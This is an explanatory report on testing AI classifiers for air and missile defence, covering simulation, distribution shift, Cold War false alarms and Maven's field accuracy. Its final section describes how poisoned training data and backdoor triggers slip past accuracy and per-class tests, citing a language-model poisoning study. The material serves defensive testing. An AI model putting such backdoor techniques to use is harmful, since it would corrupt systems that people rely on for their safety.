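| Low | Heavy jamming | No jamming | Light jamming |
| Medium | No jamming | Light jamming | Heavy jamming |
| High | Light jamming | Heavy jamming | No jamming |

The saving in trials grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 trials can include every pair of settings. Testers who cover only pairs assume that one or two conditions are enough to trigger a failure. The table contains low missiles over rough seas, low missiles under heavy jamming, and rough seas with heavy jamming, but never all three together. Testers who suspect that combination could cause a failure have to add it, or use a longer plan that covers every set of three. One success per cell is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeds only some of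 the time could still pass.

Bayesian methods let testers use earlier results when analysing new ones. Testers first state how plausible they consider each possible success rate, then update that judgement with each new result. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work for DOT&E on Bayesian methods that combine results from contractor, developmental, live fire and operational tests with results from simulation.

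One common technique gives older results less weight. Suppose an earlier version of an interceptor succeeded in all 40 of its developmental trials, and the testers begin by treating all success rates as equally plausible. They want to be 95% sure that the new version succeeds more than 90% of the time. If they ignore the 40 old trials, they need 28 new successes in a row. If they count each old trial as a quarter of a new one, they need 18. If they count the old trials in full, they need none. The number of new trials required thus depends on the weight, which rests on a judgement about how similar the two versions and the two sets of conditions are. A programme under pressure to field a system has a reason to choose a high weight, so testers should set the weight before they see the new results.

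Testers can also mix live and simulated parts in one trial. In March 2025, according to DOT&E, an Aegis ship detected and tracked a real manoeuvring hypersonic target and then fired a simulated interceptor at it. The trial gave real evidence about the radar, but its evidence about the interception depended on whether the simulated interceptor behaved like a real one. In ground tests, the agency connects real equipment, including processors, to simulated threats, so the results depend on how accurately the incoming missiles are modelled.

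Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, argue that AI makes this kind of combination necessary. Testers need a lot of data to learn how a model performs across its operating envelope, but live tests produce few results and produce them late. The obstacle is partly organisational. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers pursue different goals at different levels of realism, so their results don't fit together unless someone plans for it from the start.

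### How a simulation earns its place as evidence

A simulation can produce 10,000 engagements overnight. If the simulated interceptor succeeds in 97% of them, the margin of error from chance is about a third of a percentage point. But if the simulated decoys are easier to recognise than real ones, the true success rate might be 80%, and another million runs would reduce the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

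Testers therefore check a simulation before they use it. Verification establishes that the program computes what its designers intended, for example that a simulated missile follows the intended equations of motion. Validation compares the results with reality. Testers fly a target, record what the radar receives, and run the simulation with the same missile, flight path and weather. They then check whether the predicted and recorded signals, tracking errors and miss distances agree within limits they set beforehand. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists providing data to "anchor models and simulations" as one purpose of the agency's flights. Because validation needs these data, simulation reduces the number of flights but can't replace all of them.

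The last step is accreditation, an official decision that the simulation is good enough for a stated testing purpose. An accreditation for single missiles in clear weather would not cover a salvo with decoys.

A simulation realistic enough for a radar engineer can still be a poor source of training data for a neural network. If simulated missile echoes are slightly cleaner than real ones, which is a form of distribution shift, the network may come to rely on that cleanness and make errors on real echoes. Testers can check for this by running the trained network on matched pairs of real and simulated recordings and comparing its outputs.

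In *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems* (2025), Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues used simulation to test a learned radar detector. The detector uses airborne radar to find moving vehicles on the ground, a task similar to finding a low-flying missile among echoes from the surface. The team first measured the performance of three neural networks on a baseline of 5,000 simulated radar images. When they raised the power of the unwanted ground echoes by 6 decibels, about fourfold, performance fell sharply, and the designers enlarged the antenna in response. To search for rare and harmful cases, the team then used generative AI, which created ground echoes in less than 4 milliseconds, compared with 900 for the original simulator.

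Finding the weakness before anyone built the radar was useful, but it was a weakness the researchers had thought to simulate. The faster generator can produce many more scenes, but if it learns from simulated echoes, it will also copy the simulator's errors.

### The simulations behind missile defence assessments

For the missile defence system as a whole, DOT&E considers the simulations inadequate. The rate of independent accreditation has risen, but nobody has validated the models of debris after an intercept, and Patriot has no accredited model. A successful hit leaves a cloud of fragments, and the radar has to find the next warhead among them. A simulation with too little debris would therefore make a salvo look easier to stop than it is.

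Real engagements could supply some of the missing data, and the Missile Defense Agency has used them to find features it should add to its tests. But DOT&E has no access to the U.S. Army's data on how Patriot has performed in Ukraine.

The models of enemy missiles are also out of date. Since fiscal year 2021, DOT&E has warned that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets and threat models. The tests and simulations cover too few types of countermeasures and jamming, and too few attack sizes. DOT&E recommends adjustable threat models, which would let testers vary a missile's features methodically instead of waiting for intelligence about each new type.

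The most serious gap is in simulating the whole system. The agency was developing a detailed digital simulation that ran from the first sensor to the last interceptor, but it withdrew the funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E concludes that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. There may be good evidence for individual radars and interceptors, but there is much less for the handovers between them, where one sensor's mistake can give a weapon the wrong target.

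GAO has raised a similar concern about the future Next Generation Interceptor. It recommended that the Missile Defense Agency assess the design using simulations that fully represent the most demanding intercept conditions.

### Early warning as the hard case

Testers can at least fire interceptors at targets, but early-warning crews watch for an attack they have never seen, and almost everything their sensors detect is harmless.

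Suppose a warning system examines a million sensor events a year, and one event in ten million is a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. It therefore produces about 100 false alarms a year, while a real attack occurs on average once every ten years. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, despite the system's high accuracy.

If the designers wanted half of all alarms to be real, they would have to cut false alarms to about one in ten million events. To show that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30 million harmless events in a row without a false alarm, which would take 30 years. Checking the 99% detection rate is harder still, because testers would need 299 real attacks and the system would have to detect every one.

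Testers have to use substitutes for a real attack. Space launches and missile tests show whether a satellite can detect a rocket's exhaust, and wars supply more examples. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes that US warning satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. These launches are good evidence about detecting single missiles but weaker evidence about detecting a large surprise attack, which testers can only simulate.

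Figures from the Cold War resemble the example. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, called a "missile display conference" of duty officers whenever sensor data needed evaluation. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America in 1979, then 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats in the first half of 1980. None of those 147 possible threats was an attack. Four events in the two years led to a second kind of conference, with more senior officers, and nobody had ever called the third kind, which would have included the president.

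The two senators, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, attributed many of these detections to the satellites' sensitivity. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up similar infrared signals from other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground.

### False alarms that testing missed

The best-known false alarms of the Cold War are useful evidence even though none involved machine learning. A machine-learning detector would sit in the same kind of chain of sensors, computers and communication links, and several of the faults that caused those alarms were outside the detector.

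On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the missiles appeared because test data had entered the live warning computers. Forden and colleagues recount that officers realised the attack was false when they looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.

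Many accounts, including theirs, blame the false alarm on a training tape that somebody loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack was being used to test the computers when its output inexplicably passed to the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that it would no longer test software on the live system.

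The Air Force had accepted that computer system only two months earlier, despite GAO's warnings that it was inadequate. GAO's 1981 report attributes the false alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

The next failure occurred after the computers had analysed the sensor data. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, saw two missiles on its display, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers judged the warning false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks.

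NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning returned and sent the crews to their aircraft again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the 46-cent chip fail again under test, although a contractor's analysis still identified it as the cause. Even perfect test results for the satellites and the analysis software would not have revealed this fault. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to the other command posts. NORAD added a display of outgoing messages, introduced checks on them and changed the format of the line tests. False events were still occurring five years later, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

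The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor error. A satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. It had mistaken reflected sunlight for the flames of missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

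The designers had foreseen that danger. Forden and colleagues explain that the satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of sunlit cloud. They believe the sensors also filtered out most wavelengths of reflected sunlight. These measures reduced false alarms but delayed detection, and they could not exclude every alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. A second group of satellites later gave the Soviet Union another viewing angle, which helps to the extent that the two groups don't make the same error at the same time.

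Petrov's judgement was not the only safeguard. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that after an alarm, Soviet leaders could prepare their forces to receive a launch order, but the procedure was to wait for confirmation before giving one. They expected that confirmation to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. Scientific launches from Andøya were common, but this rocket had four stages, unusually arranged. Forden and colleagues calculate that its speed, altitude and discarded parts made it look to the radars like a Trident submarine missile, and they consider it nearly certain that the radar computers raised an alarm. Trials with the rockets that usually flew from Andøya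 would not have exposed the problem.

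## Why does accuracy fall between the laboratory and the field?

A test score describes how a classifier performs on the test data. In the field, the radar is in a different place, the weather is different and the enemy may have changed tactics, so the score may no longer hold. This difference between the data that developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

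In a simple case, the recall of the classifier at the coastal base fell from 90% in the test to about 46% because most of the missiles at the base were sea-skimmers, which it recognised less often. The classifier was no worse at recognising either kind of missile; only the mix had changed. Testers who know the new mix can calculate the new recall without another trial by multiplying the recall for each kind of missile by its share of the attack and adding the results. They can't do this if the enemy uses a kind of missile that was absent from the test, because they have no measured recall for it.

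Shortcut learning can make accuracy fall much further. A network learns to rely on any feature that separates the labels, even one unrelated to the object. Suppose a developer recorded every missile track at one test range and every bird track at another, and the two radars differ slightly in their background noise. The network can then tell missiles from birds by the noise. It would score very well on tracks held back from training at the same two ranges and might fail completely at a third site. Hiding the test data from the developer wouldn't expose the problem if those tracks also came from the two ranges.

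### Recognising vehicles by the ground around them

The best-documented case is recognising parked vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which combine many echoes collected from a moving aircraft or satellite into a picture of the ground. This task differs from tracking a missile in flight, but it uses the same kind of neural network, and the datasets are public.

The standard dataset, MSTAR, contains radar images of ten military vehicles and dates from the 1990s. Developers train networks on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and test them on 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

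Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Radar researchers have known since 2004 that target recognition models can use the background of an image to identify the vehicle in it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (synthetic aperture radar automatic target recognition), trace this to training images whose backgrounds correlate with the type of vehicle. Networks learn to depend on the texture of the ground and on how bright the vehicle is relative to it. The standard test normally doesn't reveal this dependence because its images contain the same cues as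 the training images.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer dataset that was meant to be harder. It contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken in several scenes and from many angles. There are two official ways to divide the images into training and test sets. One is random, so every scene can appear in both sets. The other uses two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) for training and three cluttered ones (a factory, a town and woodland) for testing. Shaya ran both, again with parts of the images blacked out.

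| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random division | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the first two columns, the network scores high with the vehicle alone, but it also keeps so much of its score without the vehicle that the 99.1% and 90.8% figures don't show what it is using. In the last column, the network does better without the background, because the ground it learned to rely on now indicates the wrong vehicle.

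The shortcut explains only part of the fall. The network scored 96.8% on held-back images from its two training scenes. Its accuracy fell by 74 percentage points when the scene changed, and removing the background recovered 8 of them. Some ground remained in view, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle filled about 45. The training data were also limited, as 29 of the 40 vehicles appeared in only one of the two scenes. Liu and colleagues note that they sampled the directions around each vehicle more densely in some scenes than in others, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar views.

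A network trained on a wide range of radar images can still rely on the background, despite hopes that such training would teach it to focus on the vehicle. Shaya compared SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher, which means that it relied on the background more. The two networks scored almost equally on whole images, so the ordinary test scores did not reveal this difference.

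### New angles and altered vehicles

A vehicle's radar image changes with the angle of view. Its shadow shortens as the radar looks down more steeply, and different surfaces send back the strongest echoes. In an MSTAR test of this effect, networks train on three vehicles at 17° and then try to recognise them at 30° and 45°. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) found that published methods averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. Guessing among the three vehicles would give about 33%.

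Accuracy falls much more when networks have to distinguish more vehicles. Shaya trained networks on the 40 vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, with 230 images of each, and tested them at angles missing from the training data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle.

Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. In a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0% accuracy, while dividing the images between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because fewer of them came from 30°, the useful angle. The result could be different with far more images at every angle, which Shaya did not test.

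The vehicle itself can also change. MSTAR includes variants of two vehicles, the BMP2 and the T72, that differ in details such as side skirts. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses them to test whether a network can recognise a version it was not trained on. These differences are small compared with those in war, where crews weld on extra armour and hang netting, and vehicles lose their turrets. A good score on the variants is also weak evidence that the network can recognise altered vehicles if the variants stood on similar ground to the originals, since the network could still use the background.

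### Rare cases, wrong labels and artificial images

Overall accuracy does not show how well a network recognises objects that are missing from part of its training data. Shaya simulated a reference library with gaps by training a network on all 40 vehicles at 15° but only 30 of them at 60°. When tested at 60°, the network recognised those 30 vehicles 68.6% of the time and the other ten 9.0% of the time. A network that had seen no vehicles at 60° recognised the ten more often, 22.4% of the time, apparently because the first network had learned to label anything seen at 60° as one of the 30. The first network mislabelled 89.5% of the images of the ten missing vehicles in this way.

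If only one vehicle in 40 were missing from the training data and the rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall from 68.6% to about 67.1%. Few people would notice, even though the missing vehicle might be the enemy's newest missile launcher. Testers can expose the problem by withholding each class in turn from part of the training data and reporting recall for each class.

Wrong labels distort both training and testing. In the earlier example of 10,000 radar tracks, 200 were missiles and 9,800 were harmless. Suppose the labellers wrongly marked 1% of the harmless tracks in the test data as missiles. The test would then contain 298 "missiles", and a perfect detector, which flags only the 200 real ones, would appear to have a recall of 67%. A consistent mistake is more dangerous. If the labellers marked every distant sea-skimming missile as a bird in both the training and the test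 data, the test would count a network as correct each time it missed one. A second team can find such errors by labelling a random sample without seeing the first team's answers, then checking both sets of labels against independent evidence such as the targets' flight logs.

Simulated images can fill gaps in the library, but networks trained on them are less accurate. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), Camus, Monteux and colleagues from the software company Scalian DS and the French defence ministry trained networks only on simulated radar images and tested them on the real images in MSTAR. They used ordinary 3D models from the internet, because armed forces seldom have an exact model of an enemy vehicle. The networks were 86% accurate, about 13 percentage points below networks trained on real images.

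The ground also affected accuracy, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the surface beneath it. Accuracy was more than four points lower when the training data left out the variety of real surfaces. The team then simulated every image on 30 different surfaces, which increased the dataset from 21,600 images to 648,000 and took less than four hours on one graphics card. Accuracy rose to 87%. In an earlier paper, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) mixed images from two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways, hoping that the errors would partly cancel out, and reached almost 88%.

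Higher reported figures depend on favourable conditions. Another group reached almost 95% after training on simulated images from the SAMPLE dataset. Its makers had matched the simulations closely to the actual vehicles and included images from less than a quarter of the directions around each one. When Camus and colleagues made the test slightly less favourable, accuracy fell to 66%. The useful test is to train only on simulated images and measure performance on real ones that nobody used to tune the simulator.

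Training the same network twice on identical data gives two different models. Shaya trained each network three times. The standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points on MSTAR and 0.8 points on the new scenes, so models that scored almost the same on the easy test differed more on the hard one. Training settings made a bigger difference. On the new scenes, a ConvNeXt network scored 16.5% in the published benchmark, and another scored 22.8% in Shaya's tests. Two models with equal scores can also fail on different images. To see this variation, testers need to train the model several times, test every version under changed conditions, and compare the answers image by image.

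### What military trials have reported

Armed forces publish few comparisons between expected and actual accuracy. The most quoted one dates from December 2021 and is often misread as a fall from 90% to 25%. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, US Air Force general Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that learned from the data of a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the program received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

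The 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers. The trial shows that this figure was about 65 points too high, which matters a great deal to a crew that sees a confidence score beside each alarm. It doesn't show how much accuracy the program lost, because Simpson gave no laboratory score. The sensor, its angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the account which change did the most harm. Simpson also didn't mention the number of images or what counted as a correct answer. The radar studies make the account plausible, since a large change of angle alone can reduce accuracy that much.

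Project Maven has a longer record. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and its software is now part of a large targeting system. It is used mostly for offense, but *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that Maven has also detected Iranian missiles headed for Israel.

In Somalia in 2017, more than half of the detections by Project Maven's earliest models were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). Manson explains in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the software analyzed each video frame separately, so the marks on the screen flickered as it found and lost the same object. The operators switched it off but later found uses for it. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

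Accuracy can fall when the location or weather changes. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times (2026) repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, but less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time.

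These percentages are hard to use because "success rate" and "correctly identify" could mean recall, precision or something else, and the accounts don't describe the test sets. Manson's book gives a more useful figure. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still making ten false detections per square kilometre searched. At that rate, searching the 400 square kilometres around an airbase would produce 4,000 false detections, which somebody would have to sort through.

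All these numbers describe older models, and there is no public figure for the current ones. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research institute, says that the system's performance has improved dramatically since 2024. But the assessment it compares against measured how few staff a targeting team needed, not how often the software was right. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the US agency that took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" without giving a number. Outsiders can't easily check because, according to Kraus, the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

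Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less precise but suggests that the problem remains. The Pentagon tried to adapt Maven's models to recognise Chinese warships from small drones. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the models could sometimes identify a destroyer in demonstrations, but that automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful. This was partly because the software had to be fitted to many different drones, and because ocean spray on a lens could make a model lose the ship it was following. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, although manufacturers have little reason to understate how well the technology works.

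### Better tests and warnings

Varied data help only if testers divide them well between training and testing. ATRNet-STAR has many scenes and angles, yet its developers report 96.0% accuracy for ConvNeXt when they divide the images at random and 16.5% when they divide them by scene. Part of the gap arises because dividing by scene leaves less training data. But a random division also puts nearly identical views of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets, as it would with tracks from a single missile flight. Testers of an air defence classifier could instead keep whole sites, seasons or radars out of the training data and report the score on each.

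Such a test reveals the gap but doesn't close it. The same is true of the blacked-out images, which take only two extra training runs. They do suggest a partial remedy, because training on the vehicle without most of its background raised accuracy on new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%. Both scores are still too low for deployment.

Another approach is to add an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how far an input lies from the training data and flags it if the distance is too great. How much confidence the detector deserves depends on the inputs testers use to challenge it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) assembles a good range for radar: images of familiar vehicles from a much steeper angle, greyscale photographs of unrelated objects, and random noise. Rejecting noise is easy and proves little about combat. The steeper radar images are the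 relevant test, because they look like normal inputs and are the kind that produce wrong answers.

When the cause of the shift is known, a simple rule may be enough to catch it. A radar operator always knows the angle of view, so Shaya suggests comparing it with the nearest angle in the library for each possible vehicle and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This would have caught the Air Force program's change of angle, but it would not catch camouflage, which no instrument records. Rules and detectors both send some of the cases the classifier would get wrong to a person, but neither makes the classifier more accurate. Sending cases to a person works well when an analyst has an hour to review them, but poorly when a missile is a minute away.

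### Test ranges and battlefield data

Real sensors lose data, develop faults and pick up interference. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that the behavior of learned models with corrupted inputs is poorly understood in theory, and that the models often fail abruptly and unexpectedly. Testers therefore have to expose the equipment to these conditions, which for jamming requires an outdoor range.

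In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit tested five companies' drones and radios against simulated jamming for four days at a range in Alaska. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. At first the systems had trouble holding on to targets and following their routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected. Several companies had made progress by the end.

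The trial narrowed the gap in that engineers found faults and fixed some of them within days, but it was a demonstration of prototypes and wasn't designed to measure an error rate. Such trials are also hard to arrange because small companies rarely have access to a range, and anyone who wants to interfere with GPS or radio signals needs approval under the rules of the Pentagon and the US aviation and communications regulators. Even on a range, staff can only reproduce the kinds of jamming they know about.

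The most direct remedy is to train on data from the war itself. In her interview with Bateman, Manson says that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American staff collected more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. The models then began to find targets, which the Americans passed to Ukraine.

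Retraining clearly helped, but no scores from before and after have been published, and the figure of ten false detections per square kilometre comes from long afterwards. Retraining also takes a lot of work. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and of more than 1,500 models in 2021 and 2022, the project kept about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The National Academies say that a model retrained in the field also needs regression tests, which check that it still handles the cases the previous version got right. An overnight schedule leaves little time for these tests.

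Testers also need access to battlefield data. The Pentagon's operational test office can't see the U.S. Army's records of how Patriot has performed in Ukraine, so it can't use them to check its simulations. Even full access would give testers data only on what Russia has used so far. Recordings of Shahed drones over Kharkiv are excellent material for an interceptor that must recognise Shaheds, but they are of limited use against a missile Ukraine has never faced. The same limit applies to the images from 2022. A column of tanks on an open road is easy to see from above, so a model trained on such images would still need a separate test against tanks hidden under netting.

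## Can tampered training data pass the tests?

Tampered training data can pass the tests if the attacker plants a fault that the test data never trigger. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to look for data poisoning (tampering with training data or labels), but the usual test scores can look normal after a successful attack.

### What an attacker can change

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by which part of the data the attacker changes. In label tampering, the attacker changes only the recordings' labels, for instance by marking missile tracks as birds. The network then learns to classify those missiles as birds.

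In clean-label poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to the recordings and leaves the labels correct. A reviewer who compares each recording with its label finds nothing wrong, but the network learns a false association from the changes.

A backdoor is a learned fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. To plant one, an attacker usually adds a pattern to some of the missile recordings and relabels them "harmless", leaving the rest unchanged. The network then learns to detect ordinary missiles and to ignore any that carry the pattern. This is shortcut learning, as with the networks that recognised vehicles by the ground around them, but here the attacker has created the shortcut deliberately.

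### Where a military programme is exposed

Few armed forces have enough images of their own to train a large network from scratch. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, notes that military developers are adopting the civilian practice of using public datasets and pretrained models. A pretrained model is one that someone else has already trained on a large general dataset, and the developer trains it further on a smaller military one. A backdoor in the pretrained model can survive that further training.

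Public datasets can also change after publication. Some are spread over many web domains, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that an attacker could buy one of these domains after it expired. Anyone who later downloaded that part of the dataset would receive whatever the attacker put there.

Attackers can also tamper with training data through contractors. In *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024) studied a small radar that recognises hand gestures. They list three openings for an attacker: the people who collect and label the recordings, data bought from outside, and a company hired to do the training. Wrong labels are harder to spot in radar data than in photographs. Anyone can see that a picture of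 a cat labelled "dog" is wrong, but the radar images of a push and a pull look much alike.

When training data is collected in the field, the enemy has some control over what the sensors record. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, simulated tampering at the radio transmitter, before the signals were collected into a dataset. Their classifier had to identify which of 11 methods a transmitter was using to encode its signal. With 5% of the training signals altered, the backdoor worked on about 95% of signals carrying the trigger, at the one noise level used for this comparison. However, the simulated attacker also changed the labels, which an enemy who controls only its own transmitters couldn't do.

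There is little sign so far of real attacks of this kind. Reese and colleagues report that scans of public model collections have found no coordinated backdoor attacks, and that most known cases are researchers' demonstrations. This is somewhat reassuring for a programme that downloads a popular model, but less so for one that uses a contractor to label data for an air defence system, because the contractor's work never appears in a public collection.

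### How overall accuracy hides an attack on a rare class

In the earlier example of 10,000 radar tracks, the classifier detected 180 of 200 missiles and had an accuracy of 98.8%. Suppose an attacker tampers with the training labels so that the classifier detects no missiles but gives the same answers as before on the 9,800 harmless tracks. It would still classify 9,702 tracks correctly, so its accuracy would fall by only 1.8 percentage points, to 97.0%, even though the system would be useless.

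The general rule follows from how accuracy is built up. Each class contributes its share of the test set multiplied by its recall. If missiles make up a share β of the test set and the classifier's recall on them is r, they contribute β × r, and an attack that affects only missiles can't remove more than that:

loss of accuracy ≤ β × r ≤ β

Here β is 2% and r is 90%, which gives the 1.8 points. With only 20 missiles in 10,000 tracks, accuracy could fall by at most 0.2 points. Shaya's repeated training runs differed by about that much, so a tester could easily mistake the attack's effect for chance variation. The bound holds for any kind of model, but only if the attack doesn't change accuracy on the other classes. Tampering that also causes errors on birds and airliners lowers accuracy more and is easier to notice.

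*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states the bound and illustrates it with a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Dahme relabeled 48 trucks in the training data as cars. The trained model then classified about 96% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The experiment is weak evidence that changing so few labels is enough in general, because the training data held only about 182 trucks and the 48 were about a quarter of them. For the largest version of the attack, Dahme reports changing 192 truck labels, which is more than the training data contained.

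If the test data is labelled correctly, recall per class exposes this kind of attack, because recall on missiles drops from 90% to zero. But if the contractor mislabelled the missiles before the developer divided the recordings into training and test sets, the test set contains the same false labels, and each missed missile counts as a correct answer. An independent test dataset protects against this only if different people labelled it.

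### How a backdoor passes the per-class check

A backdoored classifier can keep its 90% recall on missiles because none of the 200 missiles in the test carries the trigger, and without it the network classifies them normally. Adding more such missiles wouldn't expose the backdoor, since even 299 detections in a row would be evidence only about missiles without the trigger.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two attacks on small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images from each collection. Giving 20% of the digits random wrong labels cut one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 83% but hardly changed another's. When they planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square, the attack worked on 97% to 100% of images with the square, and accuracy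 on normal digits never fell by more than about one point. They also reported an average score that weights each class equally, which would have dropped if a classifier had failed on any one class. In most cases it barely moved.

Clean-label backdoors can pass the same check. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports an attack success rate of around 90%, with almost no effect on overall accuracy or on accuracy for the attacker's chosen class. Inspecting the labels would not have revealed the attack either, since they were correct.

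### How much data an attacker needs

Two studies from autumn 2025 seem to disagree about how much training data an attacker must poison. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that an attack on a military vehicle detector has to poison a substantial share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size they tried. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

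The Dutch team collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a coloured patch to some of the training images, labelled everything in those images as a truck, and trained two detectors. With 20% of the images altered, they tested only one detector, and the patch fooled it at most 10% of the time. With 40% altered, the patch worked up to 52% of the time, but the detector's F1 score on normal images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94% to about 72%. Any competent tester would have noticed that drop. In many cases, the detectors mistook unpatched vehicles for trucks about as frequently as patched ones, so they may have learned mainly from the wrong labels and hardly at all from the patch.

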